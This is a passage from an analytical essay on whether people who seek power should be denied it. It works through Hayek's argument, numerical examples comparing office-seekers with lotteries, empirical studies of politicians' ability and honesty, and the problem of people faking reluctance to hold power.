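Hayek also argues that a leader who wants to direct a whole society needs a large group of followers who agree on nearly everything. He thinks educated people differ too much in their tastes to form such a group, so its first members have low standards and simple tastes. It grows by recruiting people who will accept any creed if they hear it often enough. Hatred of a common enemy then holds the group together, because people agree on that more easily than on a constructive goal.

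The other part, about officials, bears more directly on the inverse principle. The regime needs people to carry out cruelty, deception and spying. People with ordinary morals are reluctant to do this, so willingness to do it becomes a way to win promotion. The work also rewards people who enjoy power for its own sake, but offers decent people little in return for the risks. Hayek quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought that the people running such a state were about as likely to dislike power as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

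Hayek gives no evidence for his view of educated people, and it sounds like snobbery, but his argument about promotion doesn't depend on it. That argument depends on what the jobs involve. A political party in a democracy may reward flattery and broken promises, but it seldom needs torturers. Where the argument holds, putting a reluctant person in charge would do little good. Hayek thought that a totalitarian dictator would soon have to choose between ignoring ordinary morals and failing. Getting rid of the jobs that require cruelty would be a better remedy.

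### A worked example

Imagine a town of 1,000 people, 50 of whom would abuse power if they had it. Suppose 40% of those 50 seek office, compared with 4% of everyone else. These invented figures illustrate how the mechanisms affect the choice between seekers, non-seekers and a lottery.

- The abusers supply 20 seekers, which is 40% of 50.
- The other 950 people supply 38 seekers, which is 4% of 950.
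- Of the 58 seekers, 20 are abusers, or 34%.
- Of the 942 non-seekers, 30 are abusers, or 3.2%.
- A lottery over the whole town picks an abuser 5% of the time.

Most seekers are harmless even here, so assuming that a particular seeker is an abuser would usually be a mistake. But replacing a randomly chosen seeker with a citizen chosen by lottery reduces the risk from 34% to 5%, and banning seekers from the lottery reduces it to 3.2%. About 94% of the improvement therefore comes from removing the seekers' advantage, and only 6% from favoring people who didn't seek the post.

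A real contest could be better or worse than a random choice among the seekers. If abusers fight hard enough that each is twice as likely to win as any other seeker, the risk rises from 34% to 51%. If voters instead recognize and reject half of the abusers, and reject no one else, it falls to 21%. They would have to reject 18 of the 20 abusers to do as well as the lottery.

So far the example ignores ability, and people who seek a job are often better at it. Suppose that 80% of seekers are competent but only 30% of non-seekers. Let an incompetent office-holder cost the town 1 unit, and let an abuser cost a further *K* units, whether competent or not. The expected cost of each method is then:

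- random seeker: 0.20 + 0.345*K*
- random non-seeker: 0.70 + 0.032*K*
- lottery over everyone: 0.671 + 0.05*K*

Seekers start with an advantage of 0.5 because they are less often incompetent, but this advantage shrinks by about 0.313 for each unit of *K*. The town therefore does better with a non-seeker once *K* exceeds about 1.6 (0.5 ÷ 0.313).

| Extra cost of an abuser (*K*) | Random seeker | Lottery | Random non-seeker |
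|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 7.10 | 1.67 | 1.34 |

The lottery picks a seeker 5.8% of the time and a non-seeker 94.2% of the time, so its expected loss is the average of theirs with those weights. It therefore always falls between the other two, and here it is always close to the figure for non-seekers because nearly everyone in the town is one. This holds only if the seeker is chosen at random, since voters who are good at rejecting abusers can sometimes do better than either kind of draw.

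The value of *K* depends on the office. The treasurer of a chess club can steal the subscriptions, which may be no worse than losing them through carelessness. A police chief can imprison innocent people, which is worse than most kinds of incompetence. The case for avoiding seekers is therefore stronger for more powerful offices. An abuser's competence may also add to the harm, since a clever thief steals more than a clumsy one. The example leaves out this effect, which would favor non-seekers further.

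Brennan and Buchanan give a general reason to expect a high *K*. They argue that someone who behaves worse than average does more harm than someone who behaves better than average does good. Their example is a monopolist who restricts output to raise the price, where the loss to society grows with the square of the restriction. Suppose half of all monopolists restrict output fully, at a cost of 100 each, and the other half don't restrict it at all. The average cost is 50, but a monopolist who restricted output by the average amount, halfway, would cost only 25. Judging an institution by how its average office-holder behaves therefore understates the damage. The argument works best for ordinary government, where the most a good official can do is get things right. It is weaker in a crisis, when an exceptional leader may prevent a disaster that an average one would not.

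### When wanting power is a good sign

Non-seekers are the better choice whenever

*K* × (abuse rate of seekers − abuse rate of non-seekers) > competence rate of seekers − competence rate of non-seekers

So the inverse principle holds only if desire predicts abuse more strongly than it predicts ability or public spirit, with each weighted by how much it matters. If less able people are more likely to run, as in the more pessimistic version of Caselli and Morelli's model, the right-hand side is negative. Seekers are then both more prone to abuse and less able, so non-seekers are the better choice whatever the value of *K*. The literal principle, which gives people less power the more they want it, also requires expected harm to rise with every increase in desire, so that someone who mildly wants the job is a worse choice than someone who doesn't care about it at all.

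To include public spirit in the calculation, suppose that 100 of the town's 950 non-abusers would do outstanding good in office, worth 1 unit each, and that 30 of the 38 non-abusers who seek office are among them. The measles campaigner would be one of the 30. About half of all seekers would then be outstanding, compared with 7% of non-seekers. The break-even value of *K* rises from 1.6 to 3 because the town now loses more by turning seekers away, although they are as likely to be abusers as before.

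The principle reverses if the office attracts good people and puts off bad ones. Suppose the post is unpaid, dangerous and closely watched, like a bishopric in the days when, Gregory thought, only sincere people would want one. Only 4% of abusers now seek it, but 20% of everyone else does, because the town is in trouble and people want to help. That makes 2 abusers among 192 seekers, or 1%, and 48 among the remaining 808, or 6%. With a rule against seekers, the town would be about six times as likely to put an abuser in charge as it would be if it chose from the seekers.

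## What does research find about people who seek power?

Researchers seldom measure the desire for power directly. They usually know only that someone stood for election or wanted a government job, and they compare such people with everyone else on ability, honesty or generosity. These comparisons help show whether people who seek power are worse than others, but they are weaker evidence about motives, because people can stand for the same office for different reasons. Some experiments examine motives more directly by giving different people different reasons to apply for the same post.

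### Are politicians less able than other people?

In Caselli and Morelli's model, less able people are keener to stand for office because they have less to give up. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction in *Who Becomes a Politician?* by matching Swedish population registers, which cover about 14 million people, to the party lists for local and national elections between 1982 and 2010. The lists contained over 200,000 candidates, of whom about 50,000 won a seat.

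For men born between 1951 and 1980, Dal Bó and colleagues also had results from the tests that about 90% of Swedish men took for military service, mostly at 18. One was a written test of reasoning. The other was an interview in which a psychologist rated traits such as emotional stability and social maturity, to judge whether the man could lead. They calculated an earnings score for both men and women, which compares someone's earnings with those of people of similar age, education and type of work in the same municipality.

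On a bell-shaped curve, someone one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84% of people. Swedish mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man in both reasoning and leadership, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above in reasoning. On the earnings score, unsuccessful candidates were 0.19 above the population average, elected councillors 0.58, mayors 1.0 and members of parliament 1.4. Family privilege explains little of this, because elected politicians outscored their own siblings by at least 70% of the margin by which they outscored the population.

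Swedish politicians also had above-average incomes before taking office, so they gave up more than most people would have. The prospect of a well-paid post doesn't fully explain why they ran, because nearly all councillors are paid only for the time they spend in meetings, and politicians were considerably smarter than their neighbors even in local parties with almost no chance of filling a full-time post. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that many had strong intrinsic motives, meaning that they valued the work itself. But those motives could include caring about schools or enjoying being in charge, and the register data can't be used to distinguish between them.

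The candidates as a group scored lower than those who won. About a quarter of candidates ever won a seat, so the average candidate was roughly 0.3 standard deviations above the population on the earnings score. By this rough calculation, about half of the elected politicians' advantage came from who stood and half from which candidates won. Swedish parties seem to have done much of this selection. They put abler candidates higher on their lists, especially where elections were close.

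Different parties may attract different kinds of people. Stockholm University's *Society's "outsiders" overrepresented among the Sweden Democrats' politicians* describes a later study, involving some of the same researchers, of an anti-immigration party. Compared with politicians from other parties, the party's politicians had lower qualifications, trusted other people less and were less motivated to serve the community.

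### Are they less honest?

Able rulers are dangerous if they are also dishonest. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) looked for a link between dishonesty and wanting a government job among 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and earned half a rupee for every point. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest totals average 147 points and reach 173 only about one time in a hundred. A third of the students reported 173 or more.

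Of the students, 43% said they wanted a government job. A student whose total was one standard deviation (21 points) higher was 4.2 percentage points more likely to want one. Students in the upper half of the totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want one than those in the lower half, though this difference was only marginally significant. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more likely to want a government job. But students' behavior in a game where they could profit by misleading another student didn't predict which job they wanted. This may be because students feel differently about cheating a classmate than about cheating a researcher.

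To test whether cheating at dice is linked to corruption on the job, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses, who played for candy instead of cash. Inspectors had already made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over more than two years. Nurses whose dice totals were in the upper half were 7.5 percentage points more likely to have been absent during these visits.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar test on 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Each student thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen and then reported the number they had thought of. They did this 40 times and earned two kroner, about 33 cents, whenever the numbers matched. Honest students match one roll in six. A student who cheats in some share of the rounds wins all of those and a sixth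 of the rest, so the number of wins gives an estimate of that share:

cheating rate = 6/5 × (wins/40 − 1/6)

A student who reports 20 wins out of 40 therefore has an estimated cheating rate of 40%. The average in Copenhagen was 42%, but around 15% of students hardly ever cheated and around 20% cheated almost every time.

The students who wanted to work for the government were more honest than the others, the opposite of the result in India. Those who ranked public administration in their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. By the end of 2017, 155 of the students had graduated and started work. Their earlier answers predicted the jobs they took, and the difference in honesty between those who went into public administration and those who didn't was about the same size, though with so few people it wasn't statistically significant.

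Both relationships are weak. In India, an increase of one standard deviation in the dice total went with an increase of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in wanting a government job. In Denmark, an increase of one standard deviation in preference for public service went with a fall of between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation in cheating. An employer can therefore infer very little about a student's honesty from the student's wish to work for the government. Barfort and colleagues also cite a small Indonesian study that found no relationship between wanting a public job and taking part in bribery in a game.

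### What pay and careers attract

Danish students who cared a lot about money, or who gave less to charity, cheated more and were less interested in government work. These two differences accounted for about 30% of the honesty gap. Graduates in these subjects could earn about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month more by starting in the private sector, so greedier students had a good reason to go there. In many developing countries that struggle with corruption, the government pays more than private employers, and officials may also be able to collect bribes. Barfort and colleagues couldn't test how much the chance of bribes matters, because all their students were considering the same, fairly clean public sector.

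The researchers asked the students to choose between a public and a private job at different levels of pay. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, the students who chose the public one had an average cheating rate of 31%, compared with 43% for those who chose the private one. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one. These were hypothetical choices, but they suggest that a large rise in public pay could eliminate the Danish government's advantage in honesty.

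Caselli and Morelli thought that higher rewards could bring able people into politics. In Sweden, municipalities that paid their mayors more relative to local earnings had more competent people in the top posts, which gives the idea some support. A pay rise could therefore attract both more able people and less honest ones. The outcome depends on how well the employer or the voters choose between them.

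An experiment in Zambia shows how much this choice can matter. The government was recruiting for a new kind of health worker, and a health ministry official wanted to know what would happen if the job came with a career ladder. The economist Oriana Bandiera, in an interview with the American Economic Association, recalled the question as "will we get people with less sense of community?" *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014) describes how the researchers tested this during the national recruitment drive, emphasizing career prospects in some of the recruitment and benefits to the community in some of it.

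Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, found that applicants who came for the career cared less, on average, about helping others, as the official had feared. The difference was confined to the less talented applicants. The additional talented applicants drawn by the career cared as much about others as the talented people who applied for the sake of the community, and they got the jobs. They did more work, more people used their health facilities, and child malnutrition fell by 25%.

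A pool of applicants can get worse on average while the people hired from it get better. This happened in Zambia because the recruiters chose talented people, and among talented people the more ambitious were no less kind. India also selects officials largely by ability, through competitive examinations, but Hanna and Wang found no relationship there between ability and honesty. A harder examination would therefore give India cleverer officials who were just as likely to cheat. Hanna and Wang suggest giving more weight to other qualities, as long as applicants can't easily fake them.

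The Zambian job offered advancement, a private reward, but little power to command anyone. An ambitious health worker gets ahead by treating patients, but the same ambition would do harm in a police chief who got ahead by mistreating critics of the government.

### Giving people different reasons to stand

Gulzar and Khan (2024), in *Good Politicians*, ran a comparable experiment with elected posts. In 2015 the Pakistani province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa was about to hold elections for new village councils, each with 10 to 15 members and a typical budget of about $20,000 a year. The researchers sent local staff to 192 villages to talk to 9,310 randomly chosen people, in practice all men, about standing for election.

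In 48 villages, the staff explained only how to stand for election. In another 72, they also said that councillors could improve schools and clinics and look after the rights of the poor. In the remaining 72, they said instead that councillors would gain respect, influence and connections, and that their children would find it easier to enter politics. This second appeal was close to what most Pakistanis already believed. In a 2022 Gallup survey, 81% agreed that people go into politics for influence and status, while only 28% agreed that they do it to serve their community.

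Gulzar and Khan later looked up who had stood for election and who had won. A year after the election, they compared each council's budget with what villagers wanted. They measured the distance between the two by taking the difference between the percentage the council spent and the percentage villagers preferred for each of four kinds of spending, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. For example, if villagers want 60% spent on services and 40% on roads, and the council spends 20% and 80%, the distance is about 57 points.

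| | Information only | Personal benefits | Benefits to the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood for election | 3.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Won a seat | 1.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Distance between budget and villagers' wishes | 68 | 70 | 61 |

People who heard about the benefits to the village were nearly twice as likely to stand as those who heard about personal benefits, and more than twice as likely to win. Their councils' spending also matched villagers' wishes more closely, with less going to roads and more to services such as schools, health care and water. Chance could more easily explain the differences between either appeal and plain information than the differences between the two appeals. Gulzar and Khan registered their analysis of candidates and winners in advance, but not their analysis of budgets, so there is reason for a little more caution about the budget result.

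The change in the budgets is surprisingly large for such a small change in who won. The staff spoke to about 48 people per village, so a difference of 1.2 percentage points in winning is just over half an extra councillor per village. Gulzar and Khan found that the appeal to public benefits also put more of the people contacted into leading positions, which have more influence over the budget. By the same calculation, this is about one extra leader for every three villages.

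Telling people about the benefits to the village made no difference when the staff did it only in private. It worked when they did it at a public meeting, and worked best when they did both. If the message had only reminded public-spirited people of their own motives, a private conversation should have been enough. Some people may have been willing to serve but afraid of looking ambitious, and a public meeting let them stand without giving that impression. Neighbors also had an influence, because candidates in these villages more often said the community had nominated them.

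A strict exclusion rule would probably have disqualified many of these good councillors, because they put themselves forward. A rule that allowed people to accept a nomination might have kept some of them. The experiment also fits Caselli and Morelli's view that a bad reputation keeps good people out of politics. But selfish people can also present their candidacy as service, and the public meetings made this as easy for them as for everyone else.

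Emphasizing private rewards gave worse results in Pakistan and better results in Zambia, but the rewards were different. In Zambia, the reward was a career in a profession where people could advance by doing useful work. The Pakistani message promised influence over neighbors and connections with more powerful politicians, which is closer to the desire for power that the inverse principle is about. The selection was different too, as voters chose the councillors while recruiters picked the health workers for their talent.

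### Callous people and people who like to lead

Psychologists have studied whether leaders have more psychopathic traits than other people, such as manipulating others, lacking normal emotional responses and behaving antisocially. Someone with these traits is probably more likely to abuse power, though having them isn't the same as wanting it. Landay, Harms and Credé pooled 92 sets of data in a meta-analysis. According to Medical News Today, they found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less likely to be good at it. Harms said that such leaders made no difference to a company's profits but that their subordinates hated them.

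The links between psychopathic tendencies and leadership were weak, and most leaders are nothing like psychopaths. More worryingly, Landay and Harms wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that organizations were completely failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when choosing leaders. Women who behaved in stereotypically male ways were penalized for it. To avoid callous leaders, an organization would therefore have to change how it judges men, whether or not it also tried to avoid ambitious leaders.

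Poor performance alone doesn't seem to keep people with psychopathic traits out of leadership. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis of workers in general, which found that people with more of these traits did their jobs worse, helped colleagues less and did more things that harmed their employer. If they still become leaders slightly more often than others, the people who promote them must be missing this or looking at something else, such as confidence.

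Research on the "motivation to lead" comes closer to the distinctions the inverse principle needs. Psychologists use the phrase to mean a person's willingness to lead, which they measure with questionnaires. Braun et al. (2025) describe three forms: liking to lead, feeling a duty to lead, and wanting the personal benefits of leading. The would-be health minister who wants the salary belongs in the last group. Plato's philosophers, who rule because they owe it to the city, would belong in the duty group.

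*Motivation to lead*, by Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, combined 1,154 results from 100 studies of people's motives for leading. Braun et al. report that both a liking for leadership and a sense of duty had positive effects. This poses a difficulty for the literal inverse principle, which would give people less power for liking to lead.

But liking to lead is different from liking to be obeyed. A village cricket captain may enjoy choosing the players, planning the match and cheering everyone up, but would be horrified if anyone were afraid of him, whereas a bully may enjoy the fear. Both could agree with a questionnaire statement about enjoying leadership. Someone who leads a team well might also use power badly over people outside it, such as prisoners or taxpayers.

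### Does power attract bad people or make them bad?

A study of people already in office usually can't distinguish the corruption that Acton thought power causes from traits they already had. If senior officials cheat more than junior ones, they may have learned on the job to cheat, cheats may have won more promotions, or honest officials may have resigned.

Among the nurses in India, for example, each extra year in government service went with a dice total about 0.8 points higher, but each extra year at the same clinic went with a total about 1.1 points lower. A nurse who had spent her whole career at one clinic would therefore be expected to cheat slightly less with each year of service. Hanna and Wang suggest that corrupt nurses may be better at getting moved to attractive posts, or that clinics may keep honest nurses for longer. Either explanation could produce the pattern even if government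 work never changed anyone's character.

The nurses cheated less than the students. 9% of the nurses reported totals so high that an honest person would reach them only one time in a hundred, compared with 34% of the students. This doesn't show that government work makes people honest, because the nurses were playing for candy at their workplace, where being caught might have had lasting consequences.

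Measuring people before they have power avoids this confusion. The Swedish army tested most men at 18, long before any of them became mayors, so the mayors' high scores can't be a result of running a town. The Indian and Danish students hadn't started their careers either. These studies are evidence about selection, but they can't show what the same people would be like after ten years in office. A student who refused to cheat for two kroner might behave differently when managing a large public budget with nobody checking.

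In the Pakistani experiment, the better budgets may have come partly from how people entered office and not only from what they were like beforehand. The appeal to public benefits changed who stood, but a man who stood after a public meeting about helping the poor may also have felt bound to help them once he won, and voters may have expected it of him. To isolate the effect of power itself, researchers would need to give it to some people at random and compare them with similar people who didn't receive it.

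### When avoiding seekers helps

The town in the previous section did better without seekers when their greater tendency to abuse power outweighed their greater ability. The results for students in India and Denmark allow the same comparison with real people. In both groups, ability had no clear relationship with wanting a government job, so the comparison depends on honesty.

The Bangalore results imply that about 54% of the students who wanted a government job were in the upper half of the dice totals, compared with 47% of the others. In Copenhagen the cheating rates themselves can be compared. A government that hired at random from each group would get these results:

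| Hired at random from | Bangalore: share in the upper half of dice totals | Copenhagen: average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who want the job | 54% | 36% |
| Everyone | 50% | 42% |
| People who don't want it | 47% | 46% |

A rule against hiring people who wanted the job would have made public servants slightly more honest in Bangalore and less honest in Copenhagen. A lottery would have had a smaller effect in the same direction in each city. The inverse principle therefore holds for the Bangalore students but not the Copenhagen students, most likely because of what each government offers. A job with good pay and opportunities for bribes appeals to dishonest people, while a modestly paid job with few such opportunities appeals more to people who want to be useful.

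This gives governments an option besides choosing different people from the same applicants. Hanna and Wang point out that measures against corruption may do more good than they appear to, because they could change who applies as well as how officials behave. A country that made bribery difficult might eventually have less reason to distrust people who wanted to work for it.

A government can cut a president's salary and audit the accounts, but it can't remove the power to tell people what to do, because the job requires it. People who enjoy control over others will therefore still have a reason to want the highest offices when all the other rewards have gone. Neither dice tests nor Swedish army tests measure how much a candidate expects to enjoy that control.

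## Can a reluctance to hold power be measured, or will people fake it?

Anyone who prefers reluctant rulers gives ambitious people a reason to look reluctant. People have pretended not to want power in order to get it since at least the Roman Empire, and in some places the pretense became part of the ceremony of taking power.

### Refusals that cost nothing

Roman emperors made a show of refusing exceptional powers, a custom that historians call *recusatio imperii*. It allowed an emperor to deny that he wanted to be an autocrat. Romans had refused powers in this way long before there were emperors but, according to *Recusatio as Political Theatre* (2014), Augustus, the first emperor, perfected the performance over several decades.

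In 220, the Chinese warlord Cao Pi pressed the last Han emperor into abdicating, then formally declined the throne three times before accepting it. There was little risk that the emperor would accept his refusals, because Cao Pi had arranged the abdication himself, as the introduction to his essays in *Military Men Touting Their Merits* notes. New World Encyclopedia's *Cao Pi* says that later usurpers followed his example.

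The best-known Christian version of the ritual refusal may be partly a legend. Wikipedia's *Nolo episcopari* calls it a myth that a candidate for bishop had to say "I do not want to be a bishop" twice out of good manners, and that only a third refusal was sincere. Infoplease quotes an editor of Blackstone, the English legal writer, who couldn't find where the phrase came from and doubted that bishops in England had ever used it. Still, the idea was familiar enough by 1749 for Henry Fielding to apply the phrase in *Tom Jones* to a lady's modest answer to a marriage proposal.

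A refusal is evidence of reluctance only if the person might lose the offer by refusing. If everyone expects three refusals, an ambitious man will refuse three times, and a man who wants to be left alone has to do something more drastic, like Prince Sou, who hid in a cave.

### Why asking people doesn't work

Asking people how much they want a town post and favoring those who want it least would fail. An argument from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information, shows why.

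Let *d* be the value in money that a person places on having the post, and *r* the value they report. Let *p*(*r*) be the power they get after reporting *r*, which here means their chance of getting the post. Let *t*(*r*) be any payment they must make, with a negative number meaning that they receive money. The person expects a benefit of

*d* × *p*(*r*) − *t*(*r*)

Now take two people, one who values the post at *d* and another who values it at a lower amount, *d*′. Both will tell the truth only if neither would do better by giving the other's answer:

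*d* × *p*(*d*) − *t*(*d*) ≥ *d* × *p*(*d*′) − *t*(*d*′)

*d*′ × *p*(*d*′) − *t*(*d*′) ≥ *d*′ × *p*(*d*) − *t*(*d*)

Adding the two conditions makes the payments cancel, and rearranging what remains gives

(*d* − *d*′) × (*p*(*d*) − *p*(*d*′)) ≥ 0

The first bracket is positive because *d* is larger than *d*′, so the second can't be negative. Therefore, under any rule where people do best by answering honestly, the person who wants the post more must have at least as good a chance of getting it.

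The town cannot get round this by paying people to admit that they are eager. Suppose the post is worth $1,000 to Ann and $4,000 to Cara. The town gives a 50% chance of getting the post to anyone who reports $1,000 and a 10% chance to anyone who reports $4,000. Cara can gain 40 percentage points by pretending to be like Ann. Those points are worth $1,600 to her, so the town must pay her at least that much for an honest answer. But any payment that large would lead Ann to pretend to be eager, because the same 40 points are worth only $400 to her.

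Under the inverse principle, a person's chance of getting power must not rise with their desire for it. For people to report that desire honestly, the chance must not fall with it either. The only rule that meets both conditions gives everyone the same chance whatever they report, as a lottery over the whole town does. The payments must then be the same for everyone too, or people would all give whichever answer was cheapest.

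Watching what people do is no better than asking them if an eager person can produce the right behavior as easily as a reluctant one. The town can treat three refusals, a modest speech or silence as a kind of report, and the same inequality applies.

The proof assumes that people know how much they want the post and choose the answer that benefits them most. It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, the result applies to desire for the post relative to desire for money, so a poor person who badly wants the post may look less eager than a rich person who is mildly curious about it. *d* covers every reason for wanting the post. A campaigner who wants to vaccinate children and a bully who wants people to obey him may both value it at $4,000, in which case their honest reports would be the same.

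The most important assumption is that lying costs nothing. Suppose that pretending to be reluctant costs an eager person an amount *L*, because they hate lying or because someone may expose them. The inequality becomes

(*d* − *d*′) × (*p*(*d*) − *p*(*d*′)) ≥ −*L*

The eager person's chance can now be lower than the reluctant person's, but by no more than *L* ÷ (*d* − *d*′). To keep Cara's chance 40 percentage points below Ann's, lying must cost Cara at least $1,200, and the town must also pay $400 to people who admit to being eager. If the post were worth $1 million to Ann and $4 million to Cara, lying would have to cost Cara $1.2 million. Faking reluctance is therefore hardest to prevent in the most powerful offices, where choosing an abuser also does the most harm.

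Outside evidence can make a lie more likely to fail, and it can also make people's own reports unnecessary. If the town has records that people can't alter, such as old complaints against them, it can give different chances to people with different records. The inequality then applies only among people with the same record.

### If the abusers hide

In the earlier example of a town of 1,000 people, barring all 58 seekers, 20 of whom were abusers, cut the risk of picking an abuser from 5% in a lottery open to everyone to 3.2%. But this assumed that seekers would keep declaring themselves after the town started barring anyone who did.

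Suppose that no abuser admits to wanting the post, but the 38 harmless seekers do. The town bars those 38 and draws from the remaining 962 people, including all 50 abusers. The risk of picking an abuser is then 50 ÷ 962, or 5.2%, slightly higher than in the lottery.

| Abusers who hide their desire (out of 20) | People left in the draw | Abusers among them | Risk of picking an abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
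| 0 | 942 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 952 | 40 | 4.2% |
| 18 | 960 | 48 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 962 | 50 | 5.2% |

The exclusion rule is still less risky than the lottery when half of the 20 abusers fake reluctance, and it loses this advantage only when 18 of them do. In general, barring a group reduces the risk only if abusers are more common in that group than in the town as a whole.

Even complete concealment raises the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but the town loses 38 willing people who would have done no harm. Barring them also lowers the competent share of the pool from about 33% to 31% if, as in the earlier example, 80% of seekers and 30% of everyone else are competent.

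The town would do much worse if it chose whoever seemed most reluctant. If abusers were better at seeming reluctant, and each was therefore twice as likely as a harmless person to get the post, the risk would rise to almost 10%. A lottery among people who haven't asked for the post gives good actors no advantage, so a town that suspects people of faking should not try to reward modesty.

### What people will pay for power

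Economists have tried to measure the desire for power by putting a price on it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of participants valued the right to make a decision at more than the money it could earn them. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have wanted power over someone else's earnings, or might only have disliked letting someone else affect their own. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that separated the desire for power from the desires for independence and self-reliance. Only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect.

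In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) removed self-reliance from the experiment by letting people pay for control over only somebody else's earnings. One player in each pair could either accept $12.30 for both of them or pay a price of at most $2 to set the other's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30.

Some players might have paid because they wanted their partner to have $16.30. So the researchers also had players choose between two fixed results, one of which was the result they had bought, with no power to set the amount. A player who had cared about the result would choose it again at the same cost. About 28% of players had paid for the power but wouldn't pay for the result alone, and they had been willing to give up more than a tenth of their potential earnings for that power.

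Nearly all the participants who cared about results gave their partner the maximum every time. Those who wanted only the power chose amounts across almost the whole range. Hardly anyone paid for the sake of power when the recipient was a charity, or when paying let a computer set the partner's earnings at random. The participants who wanted only the power seem to have enjoyed deciding for themselves what happened to another person.

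Gomez-Martinez and Herz (*Who wants Power?*, 2025) measured this desire on a larger scale, among online participants in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. For each participant, they looked for two ways of dividing money between two strangers that the participant considered equally good. They then asked what the participant would pay to choose between them instead of leaving the choice to someone else. The choice was private and the participant liked both divisions equally, so the only reason to pay was to be the one who decided.

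The method worked for 1,514 people, of whom 41.4% would pay to keep the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who would pay to choose cared less about equality, on average. They also had more favorable views of army rule and of strong leaders who don't have to bother with parliaments, and less favorable views of democracy. These results suggest that people who like power for its own sake may be less inclined to accept limits on it, though they concern people's opinions and not how they act in government.

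If lottery winners can refuse power, the people who would pay to avoid choosing can opt out, so selection depends partly on the preferences people express. If everyone who disliked power turned it down and everyone else accepted, people who like power for its own sake would rise from 41% of the original group to 51% of those willing to serve. A lottery selects people regardless of how much they want power only if winners have to accept.

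In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let participants choose how much power to buy over a partner's earnings, then sorted them by how they used it. Of these participants, 28% only raised their partner's earnings, 10% only lowered them, 37% did both, and 24% bought power no more than once. Many participants spent just as much to control points that were worth nothing.

Gidseg suggests that the people who hardly ever bought power may be the best ones to give it to. Only about a third of this group bought it at all, once each, and they all used it to raise their partner's earnings, by more than anyone else did. This would support the inverse principle, but the result depends on a single choice by each of roughly 8% of the participants.

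A selector would also have trouble finding people who want little power. The only reliable pattern Gidseg found was that people who scored higher on openness or agreeableness tended to spend more on power. On this evidence, a selector would do slightly better to avoid agreeable people. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found no link between the desire for power and any of the five main personality traits that psychologists measure.

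A town couldn't use these experiments to select people for government. Participants have a reason to be honest because those who offer more are more likely to get the power, which is the opposite of what the inverse principle recommends. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, people who wanted to choose would pay an average of about 14 pence to do so. If a low offer could lead to a seat in the government, an ambitious person would make one, gladly forgoing a choice worth 14 pence to them.

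### Giving up office

Past conduct is harder to fake than an answer to a question. Someone who has given up a powerful office seems to have shown that they can live without one, and the more a person loves power, the harder it is for them to resign.

This reasoning fails if resigning leads to more power later. Suppose a provincial governor can raise their chance of a five-year presidency from 10% to 40% by resigning a year early. The governor gives up one year in office and gains an average of a year and a half in a more powerful post. The inequality applies to the total power a person can expect, so this bargain appeals most to people who want power most. Augustus made a similar bargain in 27 BC, when he handed back his emergency powers and received others in return.

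Resignation is better evidence of a reluctance to hold power when the person had nothing to gain from it and nobody at the time regarded it as a qualification for higher office. Even then, the person may have resigned because they were ill, bored or about to lose. Once a town announces that it will prefer people who have resigned, later resignations become much less informative, because ambitious people will resign to improve their chances.

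We may learn more about a person from how they used power in a smaller post than from how readily they gave it up. A headteacher who bullied the staff is a poor choice for mayor, even if they are reluctant to take the job. Someone patient could still pass this test by behaving well until they reach an office from which nobody can remove them.

### Tests for dangerous people

An alternative to measuring reluctance is to test for traits that lead people to abuse power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, recommend developing tests for four such traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits to an extreme degree. If such tests worked, selectors could accept someone who wants power to fight measles and reject someone who wants it to bully people, and would have little need to measure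 reluctance.

Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, and Althaus and Baumann expect clever, dangerous people to lie in them. People diagnosed as psychopaths are often impulsive enough to end up in prison. The most dangerous people may be equally callous but more self-controlled, and know they must hide it. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless servants of the public.

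Research on ordinary job applicants confirms that people give more favorable answers when the results matter to them. *Testing personality in student selection* cites an analysis of 20 studies in which the same people took personality tests with high and low stakes, and scored moderately higher when the stakes were high. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* reports that faking also changes who ranks above whom, so it does harm that a uniform rise in scores would not.

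Some tests make faking harder by having people choose between statements instead of agreeing or disagreeing with each one. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found that these tests reduce faking but don't eliminate it. Faking still shifted conscientiousness scores by about half a standard deviation in the most resistant format, and by about 1.3 standard deviations in another. The effects were smaller among real applicants than in experiments.

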